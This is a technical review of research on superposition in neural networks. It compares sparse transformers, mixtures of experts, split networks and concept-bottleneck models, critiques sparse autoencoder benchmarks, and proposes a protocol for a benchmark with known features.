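The researchers scored a sample of 100 neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used only that description to sort 20 new examples into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

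| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The dense models with 1,024 and 8,192 neurons have overlapping intervals, so most of the improvement seems to come from sparsity rather than width. Circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to recover at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word, and the median was 12.

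The score is good evidence that the neurons are easier to describe, but it would miss some kinds of mixing. The active examples were drawn in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so a weak secondary role would rarely appear among them. The score could also miss absorption. Only eight neurons can be active at once, so switching off a neuron for "begins with S" whenever a neuron for "short" is active would leave room for another neuron. The description "words beginning with S" would still get a high score unless the word "short" appeared among the ten inactive examples.

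The Sparse Transformer and the loss-matched dense model have the same depth, residual width and training data, but the sparse MLPs have eight times as many weights. Even if the software used only the active neurons' output weights, finding the eight strongest neurons would take about four times as much arithmetic as running the whole dense MLP.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits on activity, and summarized their losses with the formula

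$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of MLP neurons divided by the width of the residual stream. According to this formula, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 costs no more than the model can regain by making its MLPs about 2.3 times as wide. That is encouraging, since mixtures of experts already add far more width than this.

The formula explains 94% of the variance, but its errors are large compared with the effect of sparsity. It predicts a loss of about 1.44 for the main model, whose measured loss was 1.466. At this width, it predicts that loss rises by about 0.044 when the number of active neurons drops from 64 to 8, so the error is more than half as large as the effect. The formula also has no term for loss that no model can avoid, so it would predict a loss of zero for a wide enough model. It is better for comparing models within the tested range than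 for predicting the behavior of a much larger one.

### Overlap in the residual stream

Even if all 8,192 neurons in a layer were perfectly monosemantic, their effects would have to overlap. Each neuron adds its own output vector to the residual stream, and 8,192 vectors can't all be perpendicular to each other in 256 dimensions. The earlier bound on overlaps implies that the squared cosine similarities between one vector and all the others add up to at least 31 on average. For the output vectors of all five layers together, this average is at least 159.

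The interference may be moderate because so few neurons are active. If the vectors of one layer were spread as evenly as possible, seven other active neurons of equal strength would typically disturb a simple dot-product reading by about 16% of that strength. With eight neurons active in each of the five layers, the disturbance would be about 39%. A decoder that searches for a sparse explanation could probably read them more accurately. But if the overlapping vectors are readable, they are in superposition under the definition that requires both overlap and recoverability. The Sparse Transformer is therefore, at best, free of superposition only at its MLP neurons.

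Korznikov and colleagues used these known vectors to test feature-finding tools. They trained an SAE on the output of the third of the five MLPs, giving it the correct number of latents and of active latents per token. They also trained a transcoder, a similar tool that predicts an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder's closest match to a true output vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions in 256 dimensions would score roughly 0.24.

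The SAE could have represented the true vectors exactly, so a badly chosen dictionary size doesn't explain its poor result. The result suggests that a list of features extracted only from a layer's output can be quite wrong, at least if the neurons are the right list. The researchers reasonably call the neurons an "operational ground truth". A model trained with a different limit on activity might develop different neurons for the same stories, and each set would be equally true of its own model.

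### Compressing the sparse layer

Elhage and colleagues supposed that an ordinary network is a compressed copy of a larger, sparser one. Korznikov and colleagues deliberately created such a case by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of that same sparse layer of 8,192 neurons. The dense copy had a normalized squared error of 0.078, so it missed about 8% of the signal.

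They then recorded which dense neurons responded when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the response to a typical sparse neuron. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what activated a typical dense neuron. The second number roughly follows from the first, because 8,192 sparse neurons with 20 partners each give 1,024 dense neurons an average of 160 partners. Compression alone does not guarantee that the response concentrates on about 20 neurons, and a random baseline did not show this concentration.

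One dense neuron combined the roles of four sparse neurons with little in common, involving body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. Sparse neurons that often occurred together tended to use similar sets of dense neurons. Each dense neuron's weights could also be predicted, to some extent, by averaging the weights of its sparse neurons, with those that contributed more counting for more. The predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the real weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

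This is the clearest demonstration so far, with features learned from language, of how compressing a sparse layer produces polysemantic neurons. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, which learn from text, because the dense copy learned from a sparse layer and we would expect it to mix that layer's neurons. The loss-matched dense model also has 1,024 neurons per layer, so one could check whether its neurons are mixtures of the sparse model's neurons too. If they were, there would be much stronger reason to think of ordinary networks as compressed sparse ones.

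### Mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts are attractive candidates because companies already build them to reduce computation. Elhage and colleagues predicted that they would have less superposition, and Chaudhari and colleagues tested this on a toy task of compressing and restoring features. Their dense model compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. Their mixtures of experts divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used only four or five dimensions on any one input.

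The dense model represented more features per dimension than any of the mixtures. The number fell as the number of experts grew, and the mixtures tended toward one feature per dimension. But the dense model also had lower loss at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, and this gap narrowed with more experts. The models had equal total parameters, so the dense one did four or five times as much arithmetic per input, excluding the router's. A comparison at equal arithmetic would be more favorable to the mixtures.

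Features in different experts can't interfere when only one expert runs, but features in the same expert still can. In another experiment, with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with a standard random initialization. Of the resulting 1,000 experts, 461 had no feature free of superposition. Starting each expert with its own group of features reduced this to 335. Dividing a model into experts therefore reduced superposition but didn't come close to removing it.

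In the mixtures, the transitions between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own were also mostly gradual. Elhage and colleagues had found sharp boundaries between these in dense toy models, which they considered encouraging. The gradual transitions are a slight disadvantage for a designer who wants a model with no superposition at all, since there may be no clear boundary to cross.

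Chaudhari and colleagues show that a mixture of experts without superposition exists in principle. If at most five of 100 features are active at once, one can build an expert for every set of five and have the router choose the right one. Each expert needs only five dimensions. But this requires about 75 million experts, and the router must identify the active features before it can choose an expert, which is the hard part of the problem.

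In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied 12 real language models. They trained simple classifiers on small numbers of neurons to detect each of 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. In mixtures of experts, classifiers using one neuron often did nearly as well as those using 64, but in dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, one-neuron classifiers often did badly. The advantage was larger in mixtures that use a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

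OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, so total size doesn't seem to explain the result. But the scoring method favors mixtures. Each concept's score was the best result from any layer and, in a mixture, from any expert, so mixtures had many more chances to produce a high score.

They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. The samples had equal numbers of positive and negative examples before this filtering, but a router that recognizes the concept would upset the balance. The F1 score that they used combines precision and recall. If a share $q$ of an expert's tokens are positive, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets

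$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q},$$

which is 0.67 for balanced examples and 0.95 when 90% are positive. Unless the examples were balanced again after filtering, some of the apparent clarity of the neurons may belong to the router.

A neuron that reliably detects LaTeX brackets may also respond to something outside the 58 concepts, so the test can't show that the neuron is monosemantic. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that some superposition probably remains within experts and might also exist between them. Korznikov and colleagues go further and describe the active units of mixtures of experts as still polysemantic, citing work by Guo and colleagues (2026). The two positions are compatible, because neurons can be closer to monosemantic than those of a dense model and still have several roles. Nobody has measured the overlap of feature directions in these models.

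### Splitting neurons at a fixed parameter count

Kong and colleagues split the neurons of a network that was already mostly trained, so the result is closer to "the same model" than a network trained from scratch, although it needs further training after the split. In their main experiments, they split the network after 25 passes through the data, and both the split network and the dense one trained for 50 passes in total, so splitting gave no advantage in training time.

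The most informative part of the study is its control, in which the researchers split neurons at random. On the task with eight groups of inputs, this gave about half the accuracy gain of splitting neurons along the true groups. For image classifiers, where the true features are unknown, the researchers grouped inputs by clustering the weights, and this worked no better than a random split. A network can therefore benefit from less interference without its neurons coming to represent particular features.

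The extra neurons are not enough on their own. Another control, which had the same number of neurons and nonzero parameters but let neurons split from the same original share inputs, generally did worse. The benefit also persisted in wider image classifiers when the researchers increased the number of classes along with the width, which fits the idea that the networks lacked room for features.

To measure superposition more directly, Kong and colleagues calculated each feature's capacity,

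$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

which is 1 for a feature that is perpendicular to all the others. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 0.4, and the five add up to the two available dimensions. They also measured the average cosine similarity between the neurons' weights. After splitting, total capacity was higher and similarity was lower in nearly every setting, and both changes went along with higher accuracy.

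Part of this improvement follows from the procedure. Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons doubles the ceiling. Randomly splitting each neuron's inputs into two halves also roughly halves the average similarity before any further training, because the new neurons share fewer inputs. The accuracy results are more persuasive, as is the finding that clustering the weights recovered the true groups much better after a split along those groups. These are small classifiers, and Kong and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

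### Models with built-in concepts

A designer can supply a list of features instead of hoping that clean ones will emerge. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labeled over a trillion tokens of training text. Just before the output, a module expresses the model's activations in terms of these concepts and a remainder. The score of every possible output token is then exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder.

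Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models trained on roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of compute, the concept module reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Larger models' predictions also relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. Steerling-8B is far larger than the other language models here that were designed to be interpretable, and its list of concepts comes from text, not from the model's own activations.

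However, the module covers only the last step of the computation. The transformer beneath it can use as much superposition as any other. Models of this size usually have a few thousand dimensions in their residual stream, so 33,000 concept directions in it must overlap too. An exact sum shows how much each concept contributed to an output, but the concepts need not be perpendicular, and the model need not have used them in its earlier layers.

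The more recent *MonoQPM* (2026) starts from QPM, an earlier image classifier design whose structure is supposed to prevent superposition among its final features. Those features are still polysemantic, and MonoQPM splits each into separate concepts while leaving the original model frozen. If QPM's structure does prevent superposition, QPM is a trained example of polysemantic units without superposition, though only at the end of an image classifier.

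Some projects use "superposition" to mean something else. In *SAFR*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) add penalties to a one-layer text classifier to control what they call superposition. But their measure compares the activations of different tokens in a sentence, so two words with similar meanings would count as interfering even if every feature had its own neuron. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.0% on one set of reviews and fell from 80.1% to 78.5% on another, but neither result shows whether features overlap.

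### The candidates compared

The table compares the main candidates on the choices described in the earlier sections. It has no column for the form of a feature because nearly all of these projects treat a feature as a single unit or direction. None of them provides a way to decide how many features the days of the week count as.

| Candidate | Stand-in for superposition | Place tested | Source of the feature list | Link to an ordinary model | Held equal |
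|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues | Size of circuits | Units used in 20 tasks | No full list | Equal loss, plus bridges for small models | Loss |
| Sparse Transformer, Korznikov and colleagues | How well descriptions predict activity | MLP neurons | The model's own neurons | Equal loss, plus one layer copied into a dense one | Loss, depth, residual width and data |
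| Toy mixtures of experts, Chaudhari and colleagues | Features per dimension | Hidden layer of each expert | Chosen by the experimenters | Same task | Total parameters |
| Mixtures of experts in use, Herbst and colleagues | Whether one neuron detects a concept | Neurons of the best expert | 58 chosen concepts | None | Active parameters, or total parameters in one comparison |
| Split networks, Kong and colleagues | Capacity and similarity of weights | Input weights of neurons | Known for logical tasks, unknown for images | Begins as the same trained network | Nonzero parameters and training time |
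| Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues | Use of labeled concepts | Module before the output | Tags taken from text | Similar benchmark scores | Approximate parameter count |

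## Designing a benchmark that could settle the question

Each team in the previous section measured a different proxy for superposition, so we can't rank their models against each other. A shared benchmark would help, but existing ones score tools for finding features rather than the models that contain those features. Their failures are still worth studying, because a benchmark for superposition-free models could fail in the same ways.

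### What existing benchmarks score

For the standard suite, *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small open language models and scored them on eight metrics. One metric measures what share of the model's predictive performance the reconstruction preserves. Others test whether a single latent can detect a concept such as a profession, or whether another language model can describe what a latent responds to. In one test, researchers edit latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, then check that it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

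A higher SAEBench score means that a dictionary describes a given model better, not that the model has less superposition. If we adapted the suite by treating a candidate model's neurons as the latents, every model would get a perfect score for reconstruction, and the concept metrics would reward clean neurons without checking whether feature directions overlap. SAEBench also has no list of the models' true features, so its designers relied on a range of indirect metrics.

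Some of these metrics proved unreliable even for their original purpose. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of them. One metric starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example because all the doctors in its training examples were men. Researchers then remove the latents most associated with gender and see whether the classifier gets better at recognizing doctors. On artificial data with known features, Chanin built a dictionary in which every latent had exactly the right direction and strength, but the metric ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

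Noise was another problem. On a related metric, the average score for one SAE was 0.094, and Chanin calculated that two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single comparison to be reliable. In another test, Chanin trained four variants of the same design from three random seeds each. The variants could be distinguished with confidence on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best for each seed.

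The most reliable of the audited metrics trains simple classifiers on the latents, using 113 datasets. But scores on this type of metric can saturate. On the artificial data, classifiers that used 16 latents were more than 99% accurate for almost every SAE, although the latents' average cosine similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Similarly, a model without superposition and one with merely less superposition could both get nearly perfect scores.

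### Scores that random directions can reach

Some of the Sparse Transformer's designers also worked on *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of how SAEs score when they have learned very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B while keeping some of their parts at or near random values. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at their random starting points. In another, each direction could move only within 37 degrees of its starting point.

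The restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions predict a latent's activity, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. The researchers conclude that the usual metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs.

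However, a limit of 37 degrees still lets latents move a lot. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.09. So the latents that could move may have learned a good deal. Those with fixed directions are a fairer control, and they did worse on most metrics. They scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing facts, where trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. But at one setting they detected concepts as well as trained SAEs did, with a score of 0.70 for both.

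Detecting concepts is the weakest of these tests because, with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. The same would be true of a candidate model with tens of thousands of neurons, so a benchmark needs a random control of the same width.

### Tests with known answers

A better way to check a tool is to test it on a problem with a known answer. In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and average number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth found 43%.

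The reconstruction could be so good because the features found were mostly the common ones. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations. A benchmark for superposition-free models has to avoid giving a high score to a model that is missing rare features, since those are also the features these models are most likely to lose.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a harder and more realistic version, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features form hierarchies, and some tend to occur together. The best SAEs detected active features with an F1 score of about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information was available and the SAEs failed to extract some of it.

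These tests use artificial activations, so they include no trained network whose superposition a designer could try to remove. For networks trained on board games, part of the answer is known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that learned chess from the written moves of 16 million games. The transformer has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves, so the researchers could list properties it should represent, such as a knight on f3.

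For each property, the researchers found the SAE latent that detected it best, then averaged the F1 scores to get a measure they call coverage. The best SAEs scored 0.48, while linear classifiers trained on each property scored 0.98. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights scored only 0.11, so the ordinary SAEs had clearly found something that the model learned. When the researchers combined latents to reconstruct the whole board, the score rose to 0.85. This suggests that the SAEs had split some properties among several latents instead of missing them.

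The chess model is also promising for testing superposition itself. The list contains 768 piece-square combinations, of which 736 can occur, because pawns never stand on the first or last row. The model's residual stream has only 512 dimensions, so if each combination has its own direction, some directions must overlap. One could train a wider model to see whether the overlap disappears.

But the model must also represent other things, such as whose turn it is and the notation for moves, and nobody has a complete list of them. A chess benchmark could therefore show that a candidate has superposition, by finding two listed features that overlap, but not that it has none.

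### Where absence is built in

In the classifier experiment mentioned earlier, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) removed superposition by choosing the right width. The experiment trained small networks to sort inputs into $k$ classes. Each input contained one or more numbers for every class, and the correct class was the one with the largest total. Each network compressed the input to $m$ dimensions and then calculated a score for each class.

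When $m$ was smaller than $k$, the class directions had to overlap. An attacker could then make the network give a wrong answer by changing the input slightly, without changing which class had the largest total. When $m$ equaled $k$, the directions became perpendicular and every attack failed. When Stevinson and colleagues kept $m$ fixed and increased the number of classes, the networks became steadily easier to attack. This is good evidence that crowding, and not just the small size of the networks, made them vulnerable.

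The researchers could choose the right width because they knew the number of classes. To do the same for a language model, we would need to know the number of features. For GPT-2 small, the available estimates range from 768 to 98,304, depending on the dictionary size. Someone who chose the width from one of these dictionaries would test only for superposition among that dictionary's latents.

Even the right width doesn't guarantee that directions will be perpendicular. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with ten dimensions for ten classes, and the cosine similarities between class directions still averaged 0.12 in absolute value. Much of this overlap may be harmless. Adding the same vector to every class direction doesn't change such a classifier's predictions, so ten classes need only nine dimensions. If the ten directions are spread evenly over nine dimensions, each pair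 has a cosine similarity of −0.11. With 100 classes in 100 dimensions, an even spread would give an average absolute value of only 0.01, but they measured 0.06.

A network may also leave much of its width unused. In classifiers with 384 dimensions and ten classes, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) cut the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance from 29 to 6. A benchmark therefore has to measure overlap directly instead of inferring it from width.

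Robustness to attacks can't replace this measurement either. Bereska and colleagues found that training networks to resist attacks sometimes increased their effective number of features, mainly when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity. So a network can become more robust while its superposition increases by their measure.

### A protocol with invented numbers

The most informative benchmark would combine a known list of features, as in the artificial tests, with networks that learn to represent those features. The example below compares a dense model of width 500 with a candidate of width 2,000. Its numbers are invented, except for the limits, which are calculated from the invented numbers.

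The designers first fix an inventory of 2,000 entries: 1,500 independent features, 230 pairs of a parent and a child, and 20 circular features, which count as two entries each because they need two dimensions. The most common features occur on one input in 20 and the rarest on one in 100,000. A generator draws values for all the features and scrambles them with a fixed rotation into 2,000 input numbers, so that no single number corresponds to a feature. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and must output the original feature values.

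Counting a circle as two entries is a convention, and it can decide the result. If each of the 20 circles had seven positions, like the days of the week, and the designers counted every position as a feature, the list would have 2,100 entries. The candidate would then fail before training began, because a 2,000-dimensional space can't contain 2,100 mutually perpendicular directions.

Next, the designers fix the place, the tolerance and the decoder class. They test the hidden layer's outputs and count a feature as readable if a linear map followed by a ReLU explains at least 90% of its variance. They omit the ReLU for the circles' coordinates because these can be negative. They define a feature's direction as the average change in the layer when the generator increases that feature's value and holds the others fixed. For a child feature, this means switching it on while its parent is already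 on.

With this definition, the benchmark can detect absorption. Suppose one neuron is active for the parent without the child, and another for the child. Switching on the parent changes the two neurons by (1, 0). Switching on the child then changes them by (−1, 1), so the two directions have a cosine similarity of −0.71 and the model fails. It would pass on the absorbed list, but everyone knows in advance which list the benchmark uses.

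The limit on overlap should apply to a feature's total squared cosine similarity with all the others. A limit on each pair would be too easy to meet in a large layer. If 2,000 directions are spread as evenly as possible in 500 dimensions, a typical pair has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, but the squares add up to 3 for each feature. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, a feature's largest cosine similarity with any other averages about 0.15, but its total squared similarity averages at least 20. The designers in our example set the limit on this total at 0.05. For a circle, they measure the overlap between its plane and the other features and ignore the angle between its own two coordinates.

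The budget has to allow for the candidate's extra width. Both models train on the same number of examples, but the candidate may have up to 8 million weights, while the dense model has 2 million. This tests whether a superposition-free model can match an ordinary one with up to four times as many weights.

The designers then train each model from at least five random seeds, because Chanin's audit shows how easily a comparison based on one seed can favor the wrong method. They report the result from every seed, since an average could hide that a method sometimes fails.

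For each trained model, researchers measure the packing degree, counting only features whose overlap exceeds the limit. If the dense model has 1,700 readable features and all of them overlap, its packing degree is 1,700/500, or 3.4. If the candidate has 600 overlapping features, its packing degree is 600/2,000, or 0.3. The number of readable features also matters, because a model can reach a packing degree of 0 by dropping features. The researchers also report the error on each feature, grouped by how common the features are.

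The generator can produce as many examples of a rare feature as the designers want, but a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples would hide how often a decoder's detections are wrong on ordinary inputs. Suppose a feature occurs on one input in 10,000, and a decoder detects it 95% of the time but gives a false alarm on 0.1% of other inputs. The decoder is right about 97% of the time on a balanced test, but on ordinary inputs it gives about ten false alarms for every correct detection. The benchmark should therefore report missed features and false alarms separately, at the features' real frequencies.

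Several controls show whether the test itself works:

- A hand-built network undoes the scrambling and gives each entry its own neuron. It has to pass, unlike the perfect dictionary in the SAE audit.
- A network of width 2,000 has random hidden weights and learns only its output weights. Many features may be readable from it, but a typical feature's total squared overlap should be about 1 or more, so it has to fail.
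- An ordinary dense model also has width 2,000 and 8 million weights. Comparing it with the candidate separates the effect of the training method from that of the extra width.
- The generator also draws 100 decoy features that it never includes in the input. If a decoder seems to read them, something is wrong with the decoder or the scoring.

Before training anything, the designers publish what each result would mean.

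| Result for the candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least 1,990 readable entries, packing degree 0, and errors on rare features no higher than the dense model's; ordinary training at width 2,000 leaves many overlaps | The method removes superposition at this place and budget |
| The same, but ordinary training at width 2,000 does equally well | A superposition-free counterpart exists, but width alone is enough to produce it |
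| Packing degree 0, but only 1,600 readable entries, with mostly rare ones missing | The candidate fails because it dropped features |
| All entries readable, but a packing degree of 0.3 | The candidate has less superposition than the dense model, but still has some |
| Three of five seeds pass | The target is reachable, but the method is unreliable |
| The hand-built network fails, the random network passes, or the decoys seem readable | No verdict, because the test is faulty |
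| The result changes with the tolerance, the decoder class or the way of counting circles | Superposition is absent only relative to that choice |

The last row bears most directly on whether the target is well defined. The designers can check it with little compute by scoring the same trained models again under other reasonable settings. If a candidate passes at tolerances from 0.05 to 0.2 and with stronger decoders, the exact settings matter little. The choice of how to count circles will probably matter more, since it changes the number of dimensions the candidate needs.

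### Whether the results would carry over to language

A model that passes on artificial data may fail on text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, since a tool that fails when every feature has a single direction by construction is unlikely to work on real models. They warn that real networks may contain phenomena that nobody has thought to include. Their generator has no circular features, for example. But it does reproduce several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs found better features than other designs despite reconstructing the activations less well.

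But different generators can give very different results. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, one SAE design found 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but 43% when their frequencies varied. In Chanin's audit, the correlation between one metric and the true quality of SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the artificial data. A training method should therefore have to pass on several generators with different feature frequencies, hierarchies and correlations. Failing on all of them would be strong evidence against the method, while passing on all of them would be a good reason to try it on something more natural.

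Chess would be a sensible next step, but it needs its own controls. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs trained on an early layer of the chess model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.52, although classifiers found little information about the board in that layer. When the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01, so the SAEs had apparently relied on many pieces not having moved yet. Shi and colleagues found no similar control in the benchmarks for language models.

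For ordinary text, a complete list of features may be impossible to obtain. The Sparse Transformer offers its neurons as a reference list, but all 35 released models use the same random seed, so we don't know whether another run would produce the same list. As with chess, a partial list can reveal overlap among the features it includes, but can't rule out overlap among the others.

Researchers could reduce this problem by planting features in the training text. They could invent 1,000 people, give each arbitrary facts, and mention some of them ten times and others 10,000 times. They could then check whether the candidate answers questions about these people as accurately as the ordinary model does, and whether the directions representing them overlap. The facts would have to be arbitrary, because a model could represent an invented Peruvian botanist by combining features it already has for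 Peru and botany. Planting would give a fair sample of rare knowledge, but the rest of the feature inventory would remain unknown.

### Training to the test

Once a measure is public, designers can train models to score well on it without the models having the property it was supposed to measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw something similar with SAEs that select their active latents one at a time. As the amount of superposition in the data increased, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. They were using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

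The designer of a candidate model could add a penalty for overlap between the listed features. This would be legitimate if it removed superposition in general, but the model might only move the overlap to features outside the list or to a layer that nobody tests. In our example, the benchmark's organizers could tell designers that the list has 2,000 features but identify only 1,800 of them. If the 200 undisclosed features overlapped much more than the others, the method would have separated the disclosed features without removing superposition in general. In a deeper network, the organizers could also choose which layer to test after the designers had submitted their models.

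These precautions would be hard to apply to a language model, because organizers can only withhold concepts they have thought of. A good result would therefore be more convincing from a designer who never used the benchmark's measure in training than from one who did.

### Settling for functional targets

Given these difficulties, researchers could drop "the same model without superposition" as a target and measure directly whether a model is easier to work with. They could measure circuit size, as Gao and colleagues did for their weight-sparse models, or how often a person can predict the effect of changing a unit. Both measures work on ordinary text, and neither requires a list of features or a decision about how many features a circle contains.

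The Sparse Transformer, for example, almost always predicts "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", and a circuit of 11 neurons reproduces 95% of the probability of "eat". One of the neurons seems to represent hunger. When Korznikov and colleagues set it to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, as expected. But when they removed all 11 neurons, about 20% of the original probability of "eat" remained, so the model can also reach the answer without this circuit.

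A small circuit can also leave a lot unexplained. Shi and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues (2025) found circuits of about 100 SAE latents that accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behavior on subject-verb agreement. Those circuits also included the part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct, and removing that part from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits that the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

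Predicting the effects of interventions is a stricter test, if people write down their predictions in advance and make them about cases they did not use to develop the explanation. Shi and colleagues put this kind of evidence at the top of their six-level scale of claims about features. A benchmark could give people equal time with a candidate model and an ordinary one, then count their correct predictions for each.

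There may also be better things to count than features. In one set of runs, Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition ended with 6,500 to 7,000 active pieces, whether it started with half as many pieces as in their main run or four times as many. With comparable activation-based tools, the number of active latents grew with the size of the dictionary. A count that levels off is more useful for comparing models, but this one counts parts of the computation and doesn't determine how wide a layer without superposition would have to be.

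Researchers who adopt these functional targets give up claims about everything a model represents. If someone correctly predicts the results of 10,000 randomly chosen interventions, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.03%, but only for interventions chosen the same way. An attacker can look for combinations of features that ordinary text never produces. A claim that no feature for deception takes part in a certain computation would still need a complete list of the features that do.

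They also can no longer use the model as ground truth, since two models can have equally small circuits and still represent different features. But a researcher who wants to find the cause of a particular mistake may need only a small circuit that makes correct predictions.
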